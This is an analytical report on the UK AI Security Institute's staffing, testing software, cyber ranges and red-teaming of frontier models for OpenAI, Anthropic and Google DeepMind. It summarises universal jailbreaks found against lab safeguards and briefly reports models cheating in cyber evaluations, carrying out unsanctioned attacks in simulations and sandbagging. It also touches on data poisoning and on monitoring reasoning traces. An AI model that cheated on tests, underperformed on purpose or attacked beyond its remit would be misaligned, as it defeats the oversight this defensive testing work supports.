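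This is good pay by the standards of British public research. The Alan Turing Institute, the national AI research institute, advertised a senior post at £96,000 to £115,000, about what AISI pays at level 5 (*Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems*, October 2026). But managers in government can earn more than AISI's best-paid researchers. The Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote the use of AI across departments (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*).

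Many of AISI's staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, according to The Star. Even a $2 million package is about ten times AISI's top salary of £145,000 ($195,000). Such packages presumably consist largely of shares and go to the researchers the companies want most, so a typical engineer probably gives up much less by working at AISI. The difference also depends on location, because this kind of work generally pays more in San Francisco than in London.

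AISI could not match the highest industry pay even if ministers lifted every limit on salaries. Paying 100 technical staff $2 million each would cost $200 million a year, more than twice its stated annual budget. A moderate rise is more realistic. If the average technical salary is about £105,000, the middle of the advertised range, raising it by a third for the same 100 staff would cost £3.5 million a year before pensions and tax. That might help AISI recruit or keep some engineers, but not those with multimillion-dollar offers.

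### Why they come and how long they stay

AISI cannot match the labs' pay, so its job advertisements emphasise influence on how governments handle AI, freedom from product pressure, and early access to several labs' models. That access attracts researchers because an employee of one lab would not ordinarily see its rivals' unreleased models. Losing it for a long time would therefore damage AISI's recruiting as well as its testing.

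The people who took the jobs mostly talk about public duty. Leung took a large pay cut to leave OpenAI in October 2023, and told TIME (*Jade Leung*) that decisions about AI should be made outside the companies developing it, by a body that represents the public. Some staff call their time at AISI a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, the chair, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026, so he may have given up a fortune. Few recruits can have given up that much, but the sale shows that at least one person's sense of public duty was sincere.

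Irving originally went into government to advise on policy, thinking that the best technical safety work belonged inside the labs, where researchers have more computing power and deeper access to models. Two years later Irving called this view "a bad take" and blamed it partly on "AI lab blinders". Some experiments do need a lab's resources, such as full access to the inner workings of the best models. But Irving thinks company safety teams try only a narrow range of ideas, which leaves plenty for an independent group to do.

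These accounts come from people who accepted the lower pay, and Irving was also trying to recruit a successor. Someone who chose a better-paid job at Google would give a different account. AISI's hiring record is better evidence, since it has hired more than 100 technical staff, including former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Outsiders can't easily judge whether they were its first choices.

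Less is known about how long people stay. Rajkumar, the lone researcher in 2023, left in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Irving left in 2026 to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a non-profit research organisation. The Cabinet Office said that Leung was stepping back because of personal circumstances and would also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. AISI therefore lost much of its senior scientific leadership in one year, while it was changing directors and moving to another department, but these departures don't establish a turnover rate for the other technical staff.

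The changes may have made AISI slower to deal with outsiders. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to respond properly to its request for a meeting. The delay began in the month the government announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, though the committee did not blame the change of director and there could be other explanations.

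### Skill and personal ties

Former lab staff can raise AISI's standing through their skill and their personal ties. Their skill contributes to technical credibility because they know how a lab trains a model, which tests its own researchers are likely to have run and where safeguards tend to fail, so they are less likely to waste the lab's time with a mistaken or obvious finding. They also know which former colleague decides who gets access and can call that person when negotiations stall. Such ties might get a tester access even if the tester's work were mediocre.

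AISI looks for people with both scientific standing and personal ties to the labs. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, the advertisement for its top scientific post, requires a significant body of original research in frontier AI and expects the successful candidate to deal directly with the labs and build relationships with them. This is sensible hiring, but it makes the two influences hard to separate. Someone at OpenAI who took a call from Irving may have been responding to a respected scientist, an old colleague or both, and might not have known which mattered more.

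Departures should help show whether AISI's access depends on its staff's personal ties or their skill. People who leave take most of their ties with them, but some of their skill remains in the tests they built and the colleagues they trained. If access depended mainly on a few friendships, it should have suffered after Irving and Leung left their posts. But both kept a connection to AISI, Irving as an adviser and Leung as vice-chair, which weakens the comparison. The White House also asked the labs to withhold models in September, so a lapse in access that autumn would not prove that their departures mattered.

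It is also hard to tell from comparing labs whether AISI gets access through skill or personal ties. Leung and Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, so if ties mattered most, AISI should have the best access there. Yet Anthropic chose AISI as the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos. That seems to suggest skill matters more, but AISI also employs former Anthropic staff, and its chair was an early investor in the company. People in this field have moved around so much that AISI has some personal link to every major lab.

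The best evidence of the staff's skill comes from findings that a lab can check for itself. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. The team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. OpenAI could repeat such an attack to see whether it worked, so it would have reason to take the result seriously even if it came from a stranger.

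Personal trust probably matters more where the evidence is less direct. Irving points out that developers already agree on the details of some threats, such as the misuse of models to make biological weapons, so AISI can concentrate on breaking the defences. Developers disagree widely about whether people could lose control of AI systems. If AISI warns a lab about that danger, the lab's staff have to decide how far to trust the testers' judgement, and they may listen more readily to someone they have worked with. If so, AISI needs former lab staff more to persuade labs to take an uncertain risk seriously than to break safeguards.

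### Moving back to the labs

A tester who hopes to work for a lab next may be reluctant to annoy it. This is a practical concern at AISI because its pay encourages people to leave eventually, its highly paid specialists are approved for only two years at a time, and the labs are among the richest employers that want their skills. Someone who moves to a lab also takes detailed knowledge of AISI's tests, which could help the lab prepare a model to do well on them.

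The government's formal protection is the business appointment rules, which can require civil servants to get approval for certain jobs after they leave. The taskforce announced in 2023 that these rules, and the department's policy on conflicts of interest, would apply to all its appointments. Since August 2026 the Civil Service Commission has published monthly figures on how long applications from senior civil servants take to process. The figures do not show how many testers joined a lab or what conditions they had to accept, and many of AISI's engineers may be too junior to be included.

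Tighter rules would also make recruitment harder. If AISI barred its staff from taking jobs at the labs for several years after leaving, many of the people it most wants would never join, because a tour of duty appeals to people who expect to go back to their careers. Ambition can also make a tester more thorough, since finding a serious flaw that a lab's own staff missed is a good way to impress a future employer. That argument is reasonable for flaws the lab can fix before launch, but much weaker for a finding that might delay the launch, because then both the lab and a tester hoping to work there would benefit from a milder verdict.

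The jobs taken by the leaders who left in 2026 are mildly reassuring on this point. Irving went to a non-profit, Beaumont to GCHQ and Leung to a part-time university fellowship. But their reputations let them choose where to go, and a software engineer on a temporary contract may have fewer options. The first 24-month approvals on the Commission's 2025 list expire around April 2027.

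## What has the institute's research produced?

By the end of October 2026 AISI had published almost 100 blog posts, along with free testing software, scientific papers and a long report on trends in AI. These publications are the best evidence outsiders have of its staff's expertise, but they leave out a lot of its work. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies until December 2025. The labs have therefore seen more of its work, including any bad work, than the public has.

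### Inspect, the testing software

In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, its own code for testing models, for anyone to use or change. Such tests take a lot of routine programming to send a model thousands of questions, give it tools, record what it does, restart the runs that crash and mark the answers.

A test in Inspect, called a "task", combines a set of questions or assignments with a solver and a scorer. The solver controls how the model gets from the question to a final answer. A simple solver passes the question to the model and takes the reply. A more elaborate one gives the model instructions and an isolated computer, then lets it work until it finishes or reaches a set limit. The scorer marks the result by comparing it with a known answer or having another model grade it.

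For a test of biology knowledge, the task might contain a few hundred open-ended questions, with a solver that simply asks them and a second model as the scorer. For a simulated break-in, the task might contain a single objective, the solver would be an agent with a computer on the network, and the scorer would check whether the agent had obtained a secret that only the network's administrator should have. Because the parts are separate, a tester can swap one company's model for another's without changing anything else.

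Writing a good solver takes skill, because a model's score depends heavily on the tools and instructions around it, known as its scaffold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model and raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. A tester who builds poor scaffolds will understate how dangerous a model is, and the lab's own engineers would probably notice.

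Testers also have to read the transcript of what the model did, because a high score alone may be misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has released further tools for searching and checking long transcripts, as well as dozens of ready-made tests and a toolkit for isolating agents.

Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. METR, an American non-profit evaluator, switched to Inspect from a platform it had built. Anthropic built Petri, its open-source tool for auditing models' behaviour, on Inspect. Other labs may use it too, since a company can download and run the code without telling anyone.

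### A network with no planted way in

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks on which people or models can practise attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete one, a small and weakly defended company network called The Last Ones. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research.

Earlier cyber ranges were built with a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy was not. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines, as Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. It took five months to design, build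 and secure, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

AISI gave three OpenAI models a computer on the network and told them to gain administrative control of the research section. The models had no further guidance or human help.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
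| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are convincing even though the sample is small. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 78%, the chance of such a streak would be only about one in twenty. Beyond reusing existing tools, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

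The setup favoured the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that OpenAI's safeguards were off. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, one standard Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was also smaller and tidier than a real company's, with no cloud services. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

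AISI also misconfigured the network, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. This weakens the claim that the network had no planted way in, because AISI had accidentally left part of a route open. The models still had to defeat the hardened systems inside, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The sharp difference between the models is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how they would do against a real company.

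Irregular, a private security company, reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Irregular's targets may have been harder than AISI's, or its model may have had a smaller budget. AISI and Irregular had found earlier in 2026 that models show abilities with large budgets that they don't show with smaller ones. On Irregular's individual network-attack challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, so those challenges hardly distinguished two models that Zero Energy separated completely. This is a good reason to build expensive ranges as well as short tasks.

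Henry de Zoete, who leads AISI, wrote that the models "blew through" the Zero Energy range and that AISI had expected it to last much longer. AISI's experts can evidently build a demanding test, but they misjudged how soon models would pass it. The range can now rank the two strongest models only by how quickly and cheaply they succeed. AISI had not yet tested other labs' models on it when it published the results, though *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says AISI expects to.

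AISI needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra because it already had the range. According to Constantin, AISI ran the tests between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched the model. Twelve runs of typical length would take nearly eight days if done one after another, so AISI must have run several at once.

### How far do open models trail closed ones?

In July 2026 AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones from American labs. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw it or reliably keep its safeguards in place. If open models trail closed ones by six months, defenders have about six months to prepare for an open model that can do what the best closed model can do today.

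AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on two kinds of test. For each open model, AISI found an older closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from 18 that suit someone with a technical background but little security experience to eight that usually take an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The second was a simulated network called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI averaged ten runs on this network for most models. The closed models in the table are Anthropic's.

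| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model on short tasks | Comparable closed model on The Last Ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI concluded that recent open models trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This slightly understates the gap. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not among the best of its time. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 much better. However, AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so it may have underestimated what they can do.

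The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford dozens of attempts may therefore prefer a weaker model, and measuring the open models' lag in months doesn't account for this.

Other organisations' estimates are close to AISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. Overall ability is not the same as skill at cyberattacks, but three teams using different tests all found a gap of roughly half a year, which strengthens AISI's credibility.

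AISI warned that the gap might change, because it was unclear whether open models would soon match the large jump closed models had made in April. Later that month, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

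This research required little standing with the labs, because anyone with enough skill and computing power could test the open models, and the closed ones were already commercially available.

### An experiment on political persuasion

AISI also studies how chatbots change people's political opinions. In December 2025, *Science* published research on this by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and several universities. The three experiments involved almost 77,000 people, 707 political issues and 19 language models, some of which the researchers had trained specifically to persuade. The researchers compared participants' opinions with those of a control group and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

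The researchers found that training and prompting affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size or its ability to tailor arguments to an individual, which many people had feared would matter most. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and the best prompting strategy increased it by as much as 27%. If an ordinary model moved opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% increase would raise that to about 15 points.

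The more persuasive models won people over by packing conversations with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A lab could therefore make a model less truthful by rewarding it for persuading people. But people in a paid experiment agree to have a political conversation and give it their attention, while a voter at home may close the chatbot after one message. The experiment is a better measure of how much a model can persuade a willing listener than of how it would affect an election.

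The study is strong evidence of AISI's scientific ability because independent reviewers examined it and its sample was far larger than most psychology researchers can afford. It is weaker evidence about whether labs trust AISI to test a model for weapons risks, because that testing requires different people and knowledge.

### Two years of testing in one report

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from AISI's tests of more than 30 models over two years. AISI published it on 18 December 2025, and this first edition is still the latest. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as a clear account of what AI systems can and cannot do.

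In AISI's cyber tests, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about half by 2025. The length of the cyber tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI also wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for chemistry and biology and gave them to both models and experts, most of whom had PhDs. The experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, and the best models beat them by up to 60%.

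AISI also tested whether models help people without scientific training write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Participants with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. Odds are not probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with a model would be about 54%, not 94%. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the benefit is clear but its size is uncertain. A feasible plan also doesn't show that its writer could carry out the experiment, though AISI reports from separate internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

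AISI found ways to defeat the safeguards of every system it tested, but doing so had become harder. An expert needed ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Across models in a public competition, differences in ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI concluded that the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

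Parts of the report are already out of date. It describes models struggling with realistic attacks that take many steps, but four months later Mythos completed The Last Ones. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks that models could handle was doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing. An annual report can't keep up with this, so AISI's shorter posts are more useful to a lab deciding how to protect its next model.

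The report also doesn't compare specific models or developers, though many readers would most like to see that comparison. AISI says it did not intend to make one, and it calls the two systems in its safeguard test Model A and Model B. It may have agreed to this to get access, or it may have wanted to avoid directing attackers to the weaker product. Labs may still learn from AISI how they compare with their rivals, but customers don't get that information.

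### What the labs can and cannot do themselves

If each company agrees, AISI can test unreleased models from several labs, remove the safeguards from public ones, and use the same tasks and scaffold for all of them. A lab ordinarily cannot get this access to its competitors' models, however much it spends on research. In early 2026, AISI ran seven models through two of its simulated networks.

Labs do compare products that are already public. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the Chinese model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against protected versions of Anthropic's own Claude. The result may well be right, and CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's abilities 12 days earlier. But Anthropic competes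 with open models, so readers have reason to want the same test from someone who doesn't.

AISI can also draw on expertise elsewhere in government, as it did with the National Cyber Security Centre on Zero Energy. It can publish results that a company could have obtained itself but might prefer to keep quiet. In September 2026, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models had.

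The labs are far ahead of AISI in research that requires changing how a frontier model works. OpenAI used new training techniques to make GPT-6 Astra refuse 91.5% of the requests for forbidden cyber help in its tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI can look for the requests that still get through, but it cannot retrain the model. OpenAI also monitors the model's full reasoning and requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use a new model, which are controls that an outside tester can recommend but not put in place.

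Having a model's weights also matters for research on deception. AISI has tested tools that examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. The tools worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task. AISI cannot test them on the best closed models without a lab's help.

In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models was an effective safeguard, though further training could undo it. AISI could study this because the models were open. Outsiders don't know exactly what data a closed frontier model was trained on, let alone how removing some of that data would affect the model.

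Joint research can partly overcome this. In 2025 Anthropic worked with AISI and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Anthropic had no legal duty to collaborate and had plenty of its own researchers, so it presumably thought AISI's people would contribute something. Goodwill towards the British government could also have been a motive.

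### Do papers, downloads and citations measure credibility?

A lab can learn little about AISI's research from the number of its publications. AISI's blog has 23 posts from 2024, 33 from 2025 and about 40 from the first ten months of 2026. The number has grown more slowly than the technical staff, which roughly tripled between May 2024 and March 2026. The slower growth doesn't mean the researchers have become less productive, because many posts announce partnerships or grants, one post may represent a year's work, and AISI keeps an unknown amount of research private.

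Citations measure other researchers' interest. They take time to accumulate, so they would understate the value of Zero Energy, which could be obsolete before most of its citations appear. They also favour subjects that many universities can study, such as persuasion, over tests that need an unreleased model. When a paper comes from several institutions, its citation count does not show which one supplied the ideas.

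Inspect's popularity is better evidence that AISI can build reliable testing software. Other testers have chosen it although they could build their own, and they would stop using it if it lost data or gave inconsistent scores. But it is free and switching takes work, so some will keep using it out of convenience. Download counts can be especially misleading because automated systems often install the same software repeatedly. Users can also trust Inspect's code, which they can read, without trusting AISI's judgement about whether a model is dangerous.

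References to AISI in labs' safety documents are better evidence of its standing, since they show that a lab thought the institute's work worth mentioning. But they also make a launch look more responsible, and the wording often hides how much outsiders contributed. For example, OpenAI cites offline tests and "internal and external jailbreak testing" to support its claim that GPT-6 Astra is more resistant to attacks. That description could apply whether outsiders found most of the problems or hardly any.

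AISI said its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI had already announced that rating for GPT-6.2 Astra when AISI published, so the agreement doesn't show how much AISI's opinion influenced OpenAI. The evidence of influence would be much stronger if AISI judged a model more dangerous than its developer did, and the developer then raised its own rating.

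## What do the labs gain from being tested?

A lab that lets AISI test an unreleased model must reveal some of its most sensitive work and spend its engineers' time helping outsiders attack the model. In return, it learns where its safeguards fail while it can still fix them, and it can tell customers and ministers that a government has examined the model. Saving money is unlikely to be a motive. If a four-week campaign costs about £245,000, as estimated earlier, a frontier lab could easily pay for its own testing.

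### One round of testing

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) is the fullest public account of a testing campaign. In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. ChatGPT Agent can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards and a "helpful-only" version of the model, with some of its protections removed. Testers can use the full answers from such a version to judge whether an attack has produced something dangerous or only something that sounds dangerous. OpenAI also supplied its internal rules on biological misuse and the reasoning traces of its safety monitors, which are separate AI models that check for forbidden content. AISI could therefore read why a request had failed, which an ordinary attacker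 cannot do. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts, along with some other protections, so that AISI could examine the remaining ones separately.

AISI then looked for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak makes a model do what its safeguards forbid, and a universal one works on many different requests without being redesigned for each. Universal jailbreaks matter because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker needed 20 answers and each jailbreak took six hours to devise, the work would take 120 hours with a new jailbreak for each answer, but six hours with a universal one.

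AISI gave OpenAI its findings in more than a dozen detailed private reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI fixed some of the problems by changing its software, some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and others by further training its classifiers, the smaller models that flag dangerous text. Several flaws were in the product around the model, where harmful material could pass in or out without triggering any check, so testing the model alone would not have found them. AISI then attacked the improved version, and the cycle continued through both launches.

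By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only by using sophisticated techniques and setting off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. This is fairly convincing evidence that testing improved the product, because the people who had broken the safeguards also tested the repairs. But the improvement wasn't all due to AISI. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, about what three people could do in a year, and the fastest repair OpenAI described, made in one business day, followed a discovery by CAISI.

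### Repairs and a redesign

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day as OpenAI's account, concerns its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. AISI and CAISI tested several versions of the system before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic gave them models with every level of protection, from none to full, and let them see the classifiers' scores during testing. It was in touch with them daily at critical times.

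Most of the flaws led to patches or better detection. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but left the underlying weakness. A redesign takes much more work than a patch, so it is better evidence that Anthropic took the testers seriously. But Anthropic credits the two governments' testers jointly, and it isn't clear which found the flaw. NIST, the American agency that houses CAISI, attributed the improvements at both companies to CAISI's research in partnership with AISI.

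AISI's director at the time, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. This is consistent with OpenAI's count of more than a dozen for its part. Beaumont also reported 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise on AI agents with the security company Grey Swan. Such totals are a poor measure of value, because a single design flaw that forces a lab to rebuild its defences may be worth more than thousands of successful prompts.

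The 2026 results are less comfortable for the labs. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times and disclosed the jailbreak in the model's system card, the report a lab publishes on a new model's abilities and risks. But the version it gave AISI for the final check had a configuration problem, so AISI could not confirm before the release that the new defences worked.

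AISI had more rounds with the next model and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every one, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July. The jailbreaks allowed the model to carry out long hacking tasks and did not seem to make it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported before the launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI was more definite about the four private companies that had also attacked the safeguards, stating that it had dealt with all their findings.

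AISI seems to have contributed something here that OpenAI could not get from computing power alone. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. That would cost $1.75 million at $2.50 an hour, the price assumed earlier for a more powerful chip. The best attack from those searches at first succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and OpenAI reduced that to zero. AISI's testers still got past the safeguards. They had inside information about the safeguards, so a criminal would probably have needed longer. But OpenAI ran the automated searches itself and could have used the same information in them.

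The earlier campaign was about biology and the later ones about cyberattacks, so these results don't mean that OpenAI's safeguards got worse between 2025 and 2026. Cyber requests are harder to screen, since a security engineer testing a company's defences may ask for the same help as an attacker. On OpenAI's own difficult test cases for GPT-5.6, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological examples but 80.6% of the cyber ones.

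### What a government tester adds

The state's secret knowledge of weapons could help a lab even if AISI never disclosed it. AISI's testers might read a hundred answers from a model without safeguards and tell the lab which ten would help an attacker, without saying why. The lab would have to trust their judgement, so secret knowledge is of little use to a tester who lacks technical credibility.

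Anthropic says it values governments' expertise in intelligence analysis and in working out how attackers might behave, and OpenAI writes of tapping into their national security expertise. But most of the flaws the two companies describe are ways around a filter, which a skilled private tester could have found without secret information. When OpenAI praised AISI's work on biology, it singled out the team's ability to turn knowledge of a system's design into attacks. On the published record, AISI's engineering skill has helped the labs more than its access to secrets. That record may understate the importance of secret intelligence, because findings that depended on it would probably not appear in a company's blog post.

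AISI works with competing companies, so it can try an attack that beat one lab's defences on another's. It also says it shares "best practice mitigations" for particular risks. A lab could therefore benefit from a rival's experience without either company giving the other its plans. The weaker lab gains more than the stronger one, which might worry that its best ideas will reach competitors. Private evaluators such as Irregular and Apollo Research also test models for more than one lab, so this advantage is not unique to governments.

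Labs use AISI's measurements of what their models can do and its attacks on their safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks when it had five attempts at each, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error were 12.9 and 19.8 percentage points, so chance may account for some of the difference. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, AISI's small simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. Neither of the two earlier OpenAI models had completed it. AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once it had a way into their networks. OpenAI published that warning along with its own tests. Anthropic reported AISI's results next to five evaluations of its own in the system card for Claude Opus 5.

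A lab that rates its own model's risk has a conflict of interest, and outside results make the rating more believable. Rishi Sunak argued in a New York Times interview, reprinted in The Star, that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The government also has an interest in reassuring the public. In its 2025 press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute*, it said that AISI was already helping companies find and fix flaws before their systems were widely used. A lab gains some credibility just by taking part, even if it fixes little, because few customers will read a system card closely enough to find out.

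### The agreements with Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind put its cooperation with AISI in writing in December 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company is to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and exchange information with it about signs of faster AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The agreement lasts 36 months but is voluntary and not legally binding, so the government would have no legal complaint if AISI received a model the day before its launch. It also does not define priority access, set a number of days before release or mention versions without safeguards.

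The two sides announced a research agreement at the same time. For Google DeepMind, Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas and to publish joint work. They named three subjects:

- how to monitor a model's reasoning traces for signs of trouble
- how a model can harm people's wellbeing while following their instructions correctly
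- how AI might affect the economy, using simulated work tasks that experts score

The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* also promises shared data and ideas, but does not mention models. None of these documents mentions model weights.

The company gets extra researchers for questions that matter to the whole industry but may not bring in much revenue. For example, reasoning traces are useful for monitoring only if they continue to reflect how models reach their answers, and a lab that trains its models to preserve this may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Joint research with a government could help make the practice normal across the industry. AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had collaborated on the subject earlier in 2025.

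Google DeepMind may hope for other benefits from the government. Its agreement with DSIT covers a possible "Gemini for Government" service, a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum, and priority access for British scientists to some of its research tools. Under the agreement's terms, taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for public contracts, but a company that wants schools and government departments to use its products still has good reason to stay on friendly terms with ministers. The deal cannot be why Google DeepMind first cooperated, though, because Isaac and Larter date the testing partnership to November 2023, two years earlier.

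Other labs have made similar arrangements. Beaumont wrote that the government's broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, all include commitments to work with AISI. In its last annual report, DSIT listed "access agreements with the major frontier developers" among the institute's achievements.

### Who sets the terms?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say the labs use AISI for free bug reports. The labs decide which version of a model AISI receives, when the model arrives and how long testing can delay a launch. In the 2025 biology campaign, OpenAI's own policies defined misuse, and for GPT-5.5 OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. Each company writes its own system card, so it chooses which of AISI's findings to include and how to describe them. On this view, cooperation shows that AISI is useful to the labs but not that it influences them.

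The release of GPT-5.6 supports the sceptic. OpenAI said it wanted attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak. AISI had found such jailbreaks in hours and expected to find more, but OpenAI launched the model anyway. It may have been right. AISI had help that criminals would not have, OpenAI could still ban suspicious accounts, and it argued that wide access would help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers used them. But OpenAI weighed these reasons itself, and AISI could not make it wait.

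AISI's findings led to changes in GPT-5.6's safeguards, but the US government had more effect on the model. OpenAI initially limited access to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to.

Still, the labs treat AISI as more than good publicity. OpenAI reported that AISI broke its GPT-5.5 safeguards in six hours and predicted that more jailbreaks would follow for GPT-5.6. It could have left out both details, which make its products look worse. Anthropic's redesign and OpenAI's months of weekly meetings also took engineering time, which makes them stronger evidence than the compliments in the companies' blog posts.

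Neither company's account of these campaigns mentions postponing a launch because of AISI, though a short delay would be easy to miss if the lab had never announced a date. The clearest documented effect is on what the labs released. GPT-5, for example, launched with safeguards that AISI had helped improve over the previous three months.

AISI's answer to the sceptic is that controlling releases was never its job. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the work two purposes, to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Even if a lab ignores a finding, the first purpose is met, because ministers and intelligence agencies have learned about the danger. That argument is sound, but a government that knows about a danger and can't stop the release can only try to persuade the lab. Beaumont says the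 labs keep cooperating because AISI's evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". This is plausible, although a lab that wanted only bug reports would find rigorous tests just as attractive.

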